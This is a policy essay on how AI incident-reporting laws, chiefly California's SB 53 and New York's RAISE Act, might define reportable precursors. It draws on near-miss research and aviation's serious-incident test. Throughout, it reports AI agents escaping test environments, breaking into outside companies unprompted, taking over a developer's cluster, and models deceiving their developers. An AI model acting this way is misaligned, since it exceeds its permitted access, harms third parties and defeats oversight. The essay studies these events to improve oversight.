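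The request does contain wording that could serve as a trigger for reporting. OpenAI wants developers to look for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. If the legislature added this wording to the definition of a critical safety incident, the attack would clearly count, and no one would have to show injury, deception or an increase in catastrophic risk. The word "could" would also bring in some near misses. But the wording covers only what models do to third parties, so it would exclude an outsider's theft of OpenAI's weights and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster.

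In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, an executive at an AI control company, warning that such requirements could protect large developers from smaller competitors. His objection concerns the cost of staff and monitoring technology. It applies much less to a wider reporting trigger, because a first report under SB 53 needs little more than a date and a short description.

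California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request, and the offices of Newsom and Wiener did not respond to questions about it. Wiener had said in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In early September, he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling for AI companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the pact would not replace government action. The pact also would not change the definition of an incident. Apparently, neither would SB 813, a California bill from before the attack. It concerns safety standards and a state commission on them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

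The problem was still unresolved in November. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents of this kind to become more frequent and more consequential.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the amended RAISE Act, but it will start with the same definition as California. Hochul had objected to the 2025 text because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement is more specific about harm, but for an event like the Hugging Face attack, a developer would still have to decide what counts as deception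 and whether it demonstrated a material increase in risk. The developer might also dispute whether the act covers an internal model. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company could train and test an unreleased model entirely in another state.

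## The argument from catastrophic losses and scarce second chances

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the case for making developers report such events has to rest on what may follow them. That case has four premises:

1. Rare, very large losses make up most of the expected loss from frontier AI.
2. The first such loss may be one that society cannot recover from, or one that costs too much to serve as a lesson.
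3. Precursors that people can recognize come before it.
4. Someone who receives a report of a precursor can make the loss less likely.

If all four are true, a state that waits for serious harm before requiring a report gives up its easiest chances to prevent the worst losses. But any one could be false even if the other three are true.

### Rare losses and misleading averages

An improbable loss, if large enough, can add more to the expected loss than all the common ones together. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* illustrates this with a series of numbers from an unknown source. Their average stays near 100 for about a thousand numbers, until a single value of one million raises it to roughly 1,000. An estimate made just before that value would have been about ten times too low, despite being based on hundreds of observations.

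An agency that counts only harm from AI could make the same mistake, because its yearly totals would look stable until the year of the disaster. It is unknown whether AI losses follow this pattern. Small harms repeated millions of times, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, could in principle add up to more harm than a catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the reasoning furthest. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he holds that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risks, which threaten humanity's entire future, has enormous expected value. An essay from the IEET, a technology think tank, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to outweigh any doubt about whether God exists. The essay also denies both that people are powerful enough to build something that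 would annihilate humanity and that they are too weak to recover from their mistakes.

The comparison is a fair warning against justifying any burden on developers by multiplying a tiny probability by the value of the whole future. But incident laws don't depend on this calculation, because the catastrophes they define fall far short of extinction, and a legislator can want to prevent one without any view about humanity's long-term future.

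### Learning without a second chance

In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom explains why experience is a poor guide to the worst dangers. People learned to manage risk from dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics, the world wars, Chernobyl and Bhopal. Disasters of these types happened many times, and trial and error shaped how societies respond to them. After an existential disaster, nobody would be left to apply the lesson, or survivors would have no way to undo the damage.

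The American statutes set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than this argument does. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which is on Bostrom's list, killed thousands of people, far more than the statutes require, and the chemical industry survived to learn from it. A loss can therefore be catastrophic under New York's law and still leave society a second chance. For losses of that size, the premise has to rest on the harm society would suffer in order to learn from them.

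That version is easier to defend. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, observes that organizations cannot learn by ordinary trial and error in industries where accidents have severe consequences, and that the few accidents they have provide little data. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) points out that an accident may also destroy the evidence, and that people who fear liability may keep quiet. After a precursor, the system is usually intact and witnesses are more willing to talk.

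The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for the other side. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* opens with a choice between "trial and error" and "trial without error", according to the essay *Carrying the Fire*. Trial without error requires a central authority to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Wildavsky prefers resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. A summary by Contemporary Thinkers gives two of his reasons. Most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error, and banning a slightly toxic but long-used chemical may lead people to switch to one they know much less about. By the same reasoning, a state that halted training after every alarming log might delay a model that would have made hospital networks harder to attack.

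Wildavsky did think society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the principle than about how often it applies. Wildavsky set a high threshold for applying it. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

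A duty to report precursors doesn't clearly belong to either side, because it doesn't prohibit any trials. It requires developers to share errors that have so far done little harm, and anyone who believes that safety comes from learning through error should want to hear about those. Wildavsky's objection is a good reason not to make a report automatically stop a developer's work, but a much weaker reason not to require the report.

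### A hundred failures without a catastrophe

An invented example shows how little warning a trigger based on critical harm can give. Suppose AI agents sometimes escape their test environments, and each such containment failure has a 1-in-200 chance of ending in critical harm, whatever happened in the others. The probability that 100 failures all end without critical harm is

(199/200)^100 ≈ 0.61.

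The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 39%. Microsoft Research's *The Safety Illusion* makes the same point about driving, where actions that each seem safe can together make a disaster probable.

If only critical harm triggers a report, the state receives no report before the catastrophe. If the 70th containment failure is the disastrous one, officials will learn of it and may find out about the other 69 during the investigation. If every containment failure is reportable, they will already have had 69 chances to ask what was going wrong.

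A developer might reply that 100 failures without a catastrophe prove that the failures are harmless. Statisticians have a shortcut for checking such claims, called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the probability p at which so quiet a record would have only a 5% chance:

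(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

After 100 harmless failures, the risk of catastrophe could still be as high as about 3% per failure. At that rate, the next 100 failures would have a 95% chance of including a catastrophe. The developer would need about 600 harmless failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.5%, and few people would want it to collect that evidence.

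The arithmetic assumes that every failure carries the same risk, but models become more capable and safeguards change, so last year's failures may be a poor guide to this year's. This makes a bare count of harmless outcomes even less useful. A report that explains why a failure was harmless can be more informative, because it lets readers distinguish an agent that found nothing to attack from one that a control stopped.

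### Whether precursors come first

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organizations can learn when they have had one disaster or none. They can study a rare event in more depth, with more observers and interpretations, or they can simulate experience using near misses and hypothetical histories. The National Academy of Engineering uses the paper's term "small histories" for near misses, which let an organization experience parts of an accident without having one.

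In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood its approach instructions near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later, under similar conditions, the crew of TWA Flight 514 had a similar misunderstanding and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. Similarly, a stuck relief valve misled operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio about a year and a half before another one contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

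Investigators found both of these precursors by looking backward from a disaster, so the precursors are weaker evidence than they seem. The academy warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that its causes should have been obvious. Measuring how well precursors predict disasters would also require counting the stuck valves that didn't lead to a disaster and the accidents that came without a recognizable warning.

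Safety experts have long disagreed about whether minor accidents have the same causes as major ones. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates near accidents from accidents, an idea that Tamuz traces to Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial safety. If that is right, we can learn about large events from small ones, without suffering the large losses. But a refinery that halves the number of sprained ankles among its workers has probably done little to prevent an explosion. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on risk analysis, describes accidents in well-tested systems that come from rare, unfortunate combinations of events. If each event looks harmless by itself, there may be no precursor that anyone would think to report.

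The refinery example is a reason to distrust counts of minor injuries. It doesn't show that precursors are useless, because a sprained ankle isn't a precursor of an explosion in the way that a leaking valve is. The American nuclear regulator collects reports of serious near accidents from all the plants it supervises, because any one plant has very few. Analysts can then estimate the probability of an accident given a particular precursor, using models of how a plant fails.

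Unforeseen combinations are a harder problem, especially in AI, where no comparable models exist. The academy thinks it may be impossible to define reportable precursors precisely for a new or immature technology. It suggests that even a system with a strict definition may need a way to report unexpected kinds of severe events. Some AI precursors are still fairly easy to name in advance. Theft of model weights is one, and agents breaking into outside companies without being instructed to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may be another.

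### Near misses that look like successes

People may see a precursor and still not be alarmed by it. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing and pierced the heat shield. The shuttle broke up on re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles on 65 of the 79 missions with photographs. NASA carefully inspected the damage from a similar strike in 1988, but by 2003 its engineers and managers treated foam strikes as unlikely to threaten safety, or as an acceptable risk.

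Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had modeled this kind of damage a decade earlier and concluded that it deserved attention, so the concern was not just hindsight. The rule of three supports the same conclusion, because more than 60 missions with foam strikes and no disaster are still consistent with a risk of about 5% per mission, assuming that the strikes were comparable.

The academy describes such precursors as inherently ambiguous. A foam strike that does no serious damage is a sign of both danger, because the foam hit the shuttle, and safety, because the shuttle came home. People seem to give too much weight to the safe return. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In the first experiment, students and NASA personnel rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager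 similarly after a success and a near miss, but significantly differently after a failure, although only luck had separated the near miss from the failure.

In the second experiment, two groups received the same data about failures, but one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

The invented containment failures show why that reaction is a mistake. A failure with a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe still ends safely 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% for a harmless one. One safe outcome therefore barely distinguishes between the two possibilities, with a likelihood ratio of 0.995. The fact that an agent escaped at all may be much stronger evidence, particularly if the developer had thought an escape impossible.

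The effect can be reversed. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hazards including hurricanes and storms threatening oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Reporting forms could encourage the second view by asking what stopped the event and what would have happened otherwise. The California and New York laws do not require the short first report to answer either question.

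These findings are a reason not to leave the judgment entirely to the developer, whose staff may have watched the same failure end harmlessly many times. Peter Madsen's research on NASA, as described by Design World, suggests that an organization's priorities also affect how well it records near misses. NASA recorded them better when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of its projects, and Columbia launched during a period of low reporting. But outside officials can also misjudge near misses, since the raters in Dillon and Tinsley's first experiment were judging someone else's project and still treated a lucky escape much like a success.

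### Acting on a report

In the TWA case, a warning might well have prevented the crash. The United crew reported its near miss to the airline, which alerted all its own pilots to the danger, but airlines had no established way to share such alerts with each other. The crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AI developers have already shown that they can learn from one another's disclosures. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed its incident.

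The reporting system's analysts later noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, despite following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this warning never reached the right people at the aviation regulator, which did not act until such turbulence had caused several accidents. The system's staff could advise the regulator but could not change the rules themselves.

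In American Airlines' own program, by contrast, the committee that reviewed reports included representatives of the airline's managers, the pilots' union and the regulator. The managers could rewrite procedures that reports showed to be confusing, and the union could urge a pilot to take more training. The equivalent for AI would be a recipient of reports that can warn other developers quickly and has some way to press the reporting company to fix the problem.

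In the invented example, if officials file the reports and do nothing, the chance of catastrophe over the period stays at 39%, however many reports they receive. If the first ten reports instead lead developers to a repair that prevents half of the remaining 90 failures, there will be 55 failures in total, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will fall to about 24%.

It is uncertain how often AI developers could make such a repair. They can revoke a leaked password in minutes, but they may not know how to remove a model's tendency to deceive them, though they can still restrict such a model's access or delay its release. The academy's committee firmly believed that precursor programs can be cost effective and often are, but it knew of no comprehensive study of their costs and benefits.

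### A lower threshold for harm

Someone who prefers a realized-harm trigger could accept most of this argument and propose a lower harm threshold instead. Developers would report any injury, or any loss above $1 million, so officials would learn about small disasters before large ones. Current American law partly takes this approach, because a single injury from stolen weights is reportable.

How often a low harm threshold gives early warning depends on how often minor harm comes before critical harm. Suppose that of every 200 containment failures, 20 cause minor harm and one causes critical harm. On average, the first harmful failure would be about the tenth failure, and there would be about a 95% chance that it caused only minor harm and gave early warning. If only one failure in 200 caused minor harm, and critical harm stayed as frequent, that chance would fall to 50%. If failures caused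 either no harm or a catastrophe, the first report would always come after a catastrophe.

Financial damage from agents that break into companies probably resembles the first of these cases, since many intrusions cost the victim something and few cost a billion dollars. A trigger set at a modest financial loss might have caught the Hugging Face attack. But stolen weights may sit unused for months before someone uses them to help make a pathogen. A lower injury threshold would give no warning in that case unless the thief hurt a few people first.

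Lowering the threshold is therefore a reasonable substitute where damage comes in many sizes. But it would also count many small harms unrelated to catastrophe, so it would still produce false alarms.

### Collecting precursors without calling them incidents

The argument gives a state a good reason to collect reports of at least some precursors before anyone is hurt. The reason is strongest where the harm could be very large and sudden and the recipient of a report can do something about it. But none of the four premises requires the law to call every precursor an incident. For example, a statute could require a short confidential notice when model weights are stolen, and reserve the word "incident", fuller reports and heavier penalties for events that cause harm.

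Nuclear regulation already separates reports in a similar way. Plants must report certain serious events to the regulator, and the industry's own institute encourages them to share other events through a closed system.

But labels affect what people report and study. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport that air traffic controllers did not report because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. She also found that the aviation regulator filed very similar events in separate databases, depending on whether it held the controller or the pilot responsible, which made common causes harder to find. If a state gives precursors their own category, it will need to create a separate duty to report them and let the same analysts search both sets of reports.

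## The objections from vagueness and unverifiability

Critics can make two objections to a statute that defines reportable precursors by risk. The definition may be vague, so that a developer can't tell in advance what to report. It may also be unverifiable, so that a regulator can't tell afterwards whether a report was due. A rule can have either fault without the other. "Report any theft of model weights" is clear, but a regulator may never learn of a theft that the developer keeps quiet. By contrast, many of the facts about the Hugging Face attack were public by the end of August 2026, but lawyers could still disagree about whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because that phrase is vague.

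### When a precise rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. A legislature decides the content of a rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, a court decides most of the content afterwards, when it judges what was too fast on that road on that day. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the roads first, but a standard is harder to follow because every driver has to guess what a court would think.

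A precise rule therefore pays for itself only if people apply it often enough. If it costs F more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper over N uses when

N × s > F.

A speed limit is worth almost any drafting cost because drivers apply it billions of times. A precise definition for frontier AI would be applied far less often, because there are few developers and few serious events. Suppose a precise definition of dangerous autonomous behavior would cost $2 million more in studies and hearings than the words "material increase in risk", and would save $50,000 in legal fees and officials' time per event. It would pay for itself after 40 events. If five developers each had one such event a year, that would take eight years, and the definition would be obsolete long before then.

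This seems to favor a standard, but the answer depends on the kind of event. Thefts of model weights are rare, but they are similar enough that a drafter can describe them in a sentence. If that precise sentence costs only $20,000 more to write than a vague one, it recovers the extra cost the first time a developer uses it. Agents might misbehave in much more varied ways, and a precise rule would have to anticipate them all.

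N also includes every event that somebody has to assess, even those that turn out not to be reportable. A developer that runs thousands of agents may have to assess unexpected network connections every day. It needs a rule for events that common, whether the state or the company writes it.

Kaplow treats the level of detail in a law as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can therefore be detailed, although people often assume it must be crude. For example, the drafters of the July 2025 version of SB 53 could have excluded the case of an employee opening the wrong directory by adding an exception for accidental access that ends the same day and involves no copying. The provision would still have been a rule, which a developer could have applied without estimating a probability.

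Standards have another drawback in reporting laws. If a court decides in 2029 that a developer should have reported an event in 2027, it can penalize the developer, but it's too late for the report to serve as a warning. Court decisions normally make a standard clearer over time, but with so few events and developers, there may not be a decision for years.

### What companies objected to

Industry groups complained from the start that SB 1047 was vague. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyzes an early version of the bill, quotes letters from the Chamber of Progress and from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. That version already required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the quoted objections concern other parts of the bill.

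The coalition objected to the definition of a covered model, which combined a computing threshold with a test of similar performance on common benchmarks. It saw "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice" and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected that developers had to follow "industry best practices" and the guidance of "standards setting organizations" before anyone had settled what those were. It thought the legislature should have waited for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its own work.

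These complaints object to opposite features of the wording. A fixed computing threshold goes out of date because it is a rule, while "industry best practices" leaves developers unsure what is required because it is a standard. Wiener made a respectable argument for a standard when he defended the open-ended wording, saying that the field was still changing and nobody could yet specify all the right guidance. But the committee, though it largely defended the bill, called the language "arguably overly vague" and worried about how often the bill relied on reasonableness.

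The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm by third parties. This objection is stronger against a duty to prevent harm than against a duty to report events. A developer that misjudges what it must prevent may have to redesign or withdraw a model. If it is unsure whether to report an event, it can send a short notice explaining its doubts, which takes little effort, at least for one event. Vagueness still matters to a company that can be fined for not reporting, and Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about the 2025 RAISE text as a whole.

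Numerical harm thresholds can also be hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, wrote that the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. Knowing the exact figure did not help developers determine whether their model could cause that much damage.

### What a regulator cannot see

To check whether a developer should have reported a theft of weights, an investigator needs records of who copied what. Checking whether the theft materially increased the risk of catastrophe also requires the developer's method of estimating risk and some record of what its staff concluded at the time. The developer holds all of this information and can choose the method it uses to estimate risk.

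Later events rarely settle a dispute over the estimate. Suppose a developer puts the yearly probability of catastrophe after a theft at 0.1%, the regulator puts it at 1%, and a year passes without a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 99.9% under the developer's estimate and 99% under the regulator's. It therefore favors the developer's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01, and both sides can keep their estimates.

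The objection is strong if the regulator has to prove what the risk really was. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the regulator only has to show what a reasonable developer would have believed on the evidence. Courts answer similar questions when a patient sues a doctor over a missed diagnosis, by looking at the symptoms and at what other doctors would have done. A regulator could ask other developers' security teams, or look at how the company itself behaved. If the company halted a training run and called an emergency board meeting, it will have trouble arguing that nobody thought the risk had changed.

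### Requiring the answer before the report

Even an honest developer may not know at first whether an event is evidence of increased risk. Arnold and Llerena therefore think current laws get the order wrong, because they require developers to make this judgment before reporting, when the report should help people make it.

They illustrate this with questions about the Hugging Face attack, some of which the researcher Stephen Casper had posed. How hard was the test environment to escape? Did the prompts and incentives push the agents towards cheating, or did the behavior emerge more naturally? How much did the models differ from those on sale, and how much work did it take to regain control? An agent that escapes a badly configured test after heavy prompting gives outsiders much weaker evidence of future danger than one that defeats strong controls unprompted. In July only OpenAI could have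 answered most of these questions.

The SB 1047 coalition similarly argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" by requiring them to certify a model's safety before training, when they needed to train it to find out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required developers to determine before training whether they could certify the model and to add safeguards if they couldn't. A reporting law could likewise specify what a developer must do while the answer is unknown.

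Arnold and Llerena's argument is mainly about the deception clause in California's and New York's laws, which doesn't require harm. A developer has to report only once it knows that its model used deception and that this demonstrated materially increased risk. The argument therefore counts against risk triggers that are hard to satisfy. The 2025 RAISE text was easier to satisfy, but it too required "demonstrable" evidence that risk had increased. Some harm triggers are circular in the same way. If a hospital's systems fail and a patient dies, a developer may not have to report until it establishes that its model was involved, although a report might be what prompts an investigation.

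So the argument is against requiring too much proof, and it doesn't settle whether that proof should concern risk or harm. A law can avoid the circle by basing the first report on something staff can observe directly, such as weights leaving secure storage or an agent reaching the internet without permission, and leaving the assessment of risk for later. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where a full report would interfere with repairs, with the details to follow once the event is over or when officials ask. They would also give officials investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

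### Reasons not to look

A developer that would have to report what it finds has a reason not to investigate. Suppose a monitoring system flags odd activity by an agent, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that a $100,000 investigation would uncover a reportable incident. A report would cost it $2 million in lost business and legal fees. If it investigates and obeys the law, its expected cost is

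$0.1 million + 20% × $2 million = $0.5 million.

If it ignores the alert, there is a 10% chance that a real incident comes out anyway. The company then loses the same $2 million and pays a $1 million fine, the maximum in SB 53 and for a first violation of the amended RAISE Act. The expected cost is

20% × 10% × $3 million = $0.06 million.

With these invented numbers, not investigating saves $440,000. Investigating would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure exceeded 83%, or about 21% with the $10 million maximum in the 2025 RAISE text.

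The calculation leaves out what the company gains by knowing. A developer whose weights may have been stolen has a strong commercial reason to find out, whatever the law says. Developers are more tempted not to investigate when the danger falls mainly on other people, as when an agent has been probing strangers' servers. Realized-harm triggers create the same temptation, because a developer that suspects a criminal used its model can decide not to search the logs.

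New York's reasonable-belief standard solves only part of this problem. It stops a company from delaying a report by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from its logs, but the company may still be able to delay by not reading them. A legislature could close this gap by starting the reporting period when a competent developer should have known of the incident, or by requiring developers to investigate certain alerts. OpenAI's August proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing would also help, because monitoring would make incidents harder to miss.

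Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding a problem its rivals never looked for. They also favor periodic reports on models that are not public. METR and others have argued that a fixed schedule removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. A schedule also gives a company less reason to avoid discoveries, since it has to file a report anyway. But periodic reports would arrive too late for an attack in progress, so they can only supplement a duty to report urgent events.

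### Aviation's serious incident

Airlines and regulators have worked with a risk-based definition for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes its rules for investigating crashes as Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), defines a serious incident as one with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. ICAO's March 2026 announcement of changes to the annex mentions no change to this definition.

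"High probability" is about as vague as "materially increased risk". The annex makes it usable with a test and a list. The test has two steps:

1. Consider whether there is a credible way in which the incident could have become an accident.
2. Ignore the defenses that failed, and assess those that worked and any that were still in place behind them.

Nobody has to calculate a probability to classify an event. It is an ordinary incident if several remaining defenses would all have had to fail for an accident to happen, and a serious one if few or none remained or only luck prevented the accident.

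The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) works through examples. If two aircraft come too close but both crews follow their automatic collision warnings, the defenses were probably effective. If the aircraft pass within 100 feet and the controllers notice only then, the incident is serious. The bureau stresses that the imagined accident must be realistic, since otherwise every incident would look catastrophic. This warning also applies to AI, where almost any malfunction can be connected to an imagined disaster.

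The table applies the test to four AI events, replacing "accident" with "critical harm". The first three events are invented, and all the answers are inferences.

| Event | What could credibly have followed | Defenses that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses an employee's shared password | Misuse of the model | The model's refusals, monitoring, and the power to cancel the account | Ordinary incident |
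| An agent escapes its test environment, and a second barrier stops it | An attack on another company | The second barrier, plus monitoring and the other company's security | Ordinary incident |
| A thief copies a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus | Mass casualties | The thief's good will and the practical difficulty of the work | Serious incident |
| The Hugging Face attack | Very costly damage to several companies | For several days, mainly the victims' own security | Probably serious, if damage of $1 billion was credible |

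The test gives sensible results here, but the last row shows a weakness. In aviation, an accident can be a single serious injury or damage that needs a major repair, so it is usually only a step or two from the incident. Critical harm is much further away, and analysts understand the defenses in between much less well. A legislature that borrowed the test would probably do better to use a lesser harm as the imagined outcome, such as a destructive attack on one company. That harm could still be above the minimum in current American laws. In California, for example, a simple broken finger is enough for a report if a developer has lost control of its model, although Annex 13 does not count it as a serious injury.

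The annex also lists 20 examples, from near collisions to cabin fires. The list is not exhaustive, and a listed event may not be serious if effective defenses remained. The same arrangement works in binding law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) has a similar list in an annex, which describes it as guidance on the definition.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports that some countries nevertheless used the list as a checklist. It also notes a suggestion that countries investigate too few serious incidents, based on the proportion of these in ICAO's collection of investigation reports. The bureau's remedy was to separate reporting from classification. Under rules that took effect in 2023, people in Australian aviation have to report every listed event to the bureau, which then decides whether an accident was highly probable. ICAO has since repeated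 this advice in workshop material, which adds that authorities should receive reports of unlisted events that suggest an accident was highly probable.

This division of work answers much of both complaints. The person reporting needs to know only that an event is on the list, and an official who has seen similar events at other companies judges the risk. The division also avoids the circle that Arnold and Llerena describe. It mainly requires an agency with enough expertise to classify events, which a new state office may take years to acquire.

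### Events that nobody listed

A list drawn from past experience may miss the event that matters most. The crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, which killed all 189 people aboard, is a useful test because the cause was new. An automated anti-stall system pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, pilots flying the same aircraft the day before had a similar problem. They switched the system off and flew by hand to Jakarta, although Indonesian investigators later said they should have cut the flight short.

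No list could have named that fault in advance, but the current list in Annex 13 includes system failures that "caused or could have caused difficulties controlling the aircraft", which seems to fit the earlier flight well. An entry that describes an effect can cover causes nobody has thought of. The failure was in the information passed on. The official findings, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces them, state that the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the emergency checklist the crew had used. Neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about them.

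The American AI lists also contain both narrow and broad entries. No entry in the July 2025 version of SB 53 describes hundreds of agents coordinating an attack, and that version would have covered the Hugging Face attack mainly because of the victim's costs. The entry for unrequested autonomous behavior in the 2025 RAISE text easily fits the attack, but it is so broad that it needed the condition about risk.

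A list therefore can't fully replace a judgment about risk. Narrow entries can stand alone, but broad ones need some limit, and events no one anticipated need a general clause. A legislature could combine the three by requiring developers to report any theft of weights, any agent that gains access to outside systems without permission, and anything else they reasonably believe shows a serious new danger. Only the last part would then be vague.

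An agency can also update a list, though aviation has been slow to do so. ICAO introduced its examples in 1994, and its record of amendments shows no change to their content until 2009. It revised them again in 2010, 2013 and 2020. An AI list would be useless after fifteen years without revision, so the power to amend it should probably lie with a regulator rather than a legislature. New York's office can at least consider additional reporting requirements. In the meantime, it could publish worked examples like the Australian ones to show developers how it interprets the current wording.

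### Records, auditors and employees

A company can hide events even when the reporting triggers are clear, so a regulator also needs a way to check. The easiest way is to require a dated note whenever a company considers reporting an event and decides against it. The note would give the facts, the reasons and, if the trigger depends on risk, the estimates before and after the event. Even if the regulator can't verify the probability of catastrophe, it can check that the company applied its own method consistently. There would also be evidence if a developer raised its earlier estimate the day after a theft to make the increase look smaller.

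But a company can leave out an event, which is the main reason for outside audits. The Future of Life Institute recommended them in its letter on SB 1047, arguing that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed that the state agency in the bill either audit developers itself or certify other firms to do it. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

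However, an auditor can check only what the company allows it to see. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave it no access to the company's safeguards and response, which a regulator would most need to examine to decide whether a report was late. ICAO adopted changes in March 2026, applicable from November 2028, that require accident investigators to have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. An AI auditor who depends on a voluntary contract has no comparable right.

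Employees may know about an event that never reached the files. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and from retaliating against them afterwards. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the law. Reasonable cause is much easier to establish when the reporting trigger is precise. An engineer who saw the weights leave the server, and knows that the company reported nothing, can be fairly sure of a violation. If the law requires a report only when the risk has materially increased, the same engineer has to judge whether the company's risk team was wrong before deciding whether to jeopardize their career by speaking up.

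## The objections from over-reporting and dilution

Even with a clear reporting trigger and the means to check it, officials could receive more reports than they can use. California may soon face this problem. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations he released on 18 November.

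Critics of a broader trigger can raise two objections. The first is over-reporting, where officials receive so many reports of harmless events that they miss the dangerous ones. The second is dilution, where the word "incident" covers so much that a count of incidents no longer measures harm. A state could have either problem alone. A million reports of real injuries would overwhelm an agency, but the count would still measure harm. A total of twelve incidents, ten of them harmless, could mislead the public even if officials had no trouble handling the reports.

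### What a false report costs

In an invented example, frontier developers notice 1,000 odd events in a year, five of which are true precursors of a catastrophe. A risk-evidence trigger catches 90% of the precursors but also flags 10% of the other 995 events. On average, officials receive 4.5 true reports and 99.5 false ones.

Only about 4% of the reported events are precursors, but that is almost nine times the 0.5% rate among all the original events.

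Suppose a realized-harm trigger would have caught one of the five precursors, because that one hurt somebody, and produced no false reports. The risk trigger catches 3.5 more precursors and produces 99.5 false reports, or about 28 for each extra precursor. If each false report costs the developer and the state a combined $5,000 in staff time, the risk trigger is worth having when catching an extra precursor is worth more than about $142,000. An early warning about a possible $1 billion loss is worth that much if it lowers the probability of the loss by one in 7,000.

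False reports take up staff time and also make true ones harder to spot. Suppose officials always recognize the one precursor they would hear about under the harm trigger. Under the risk trigger they would hear about 4.5, so they would catch fewer only if they recognized less than 22% of them. Officials who read all 104 reports carefully should do much better than that, but they might not if there were 100,000 reports.

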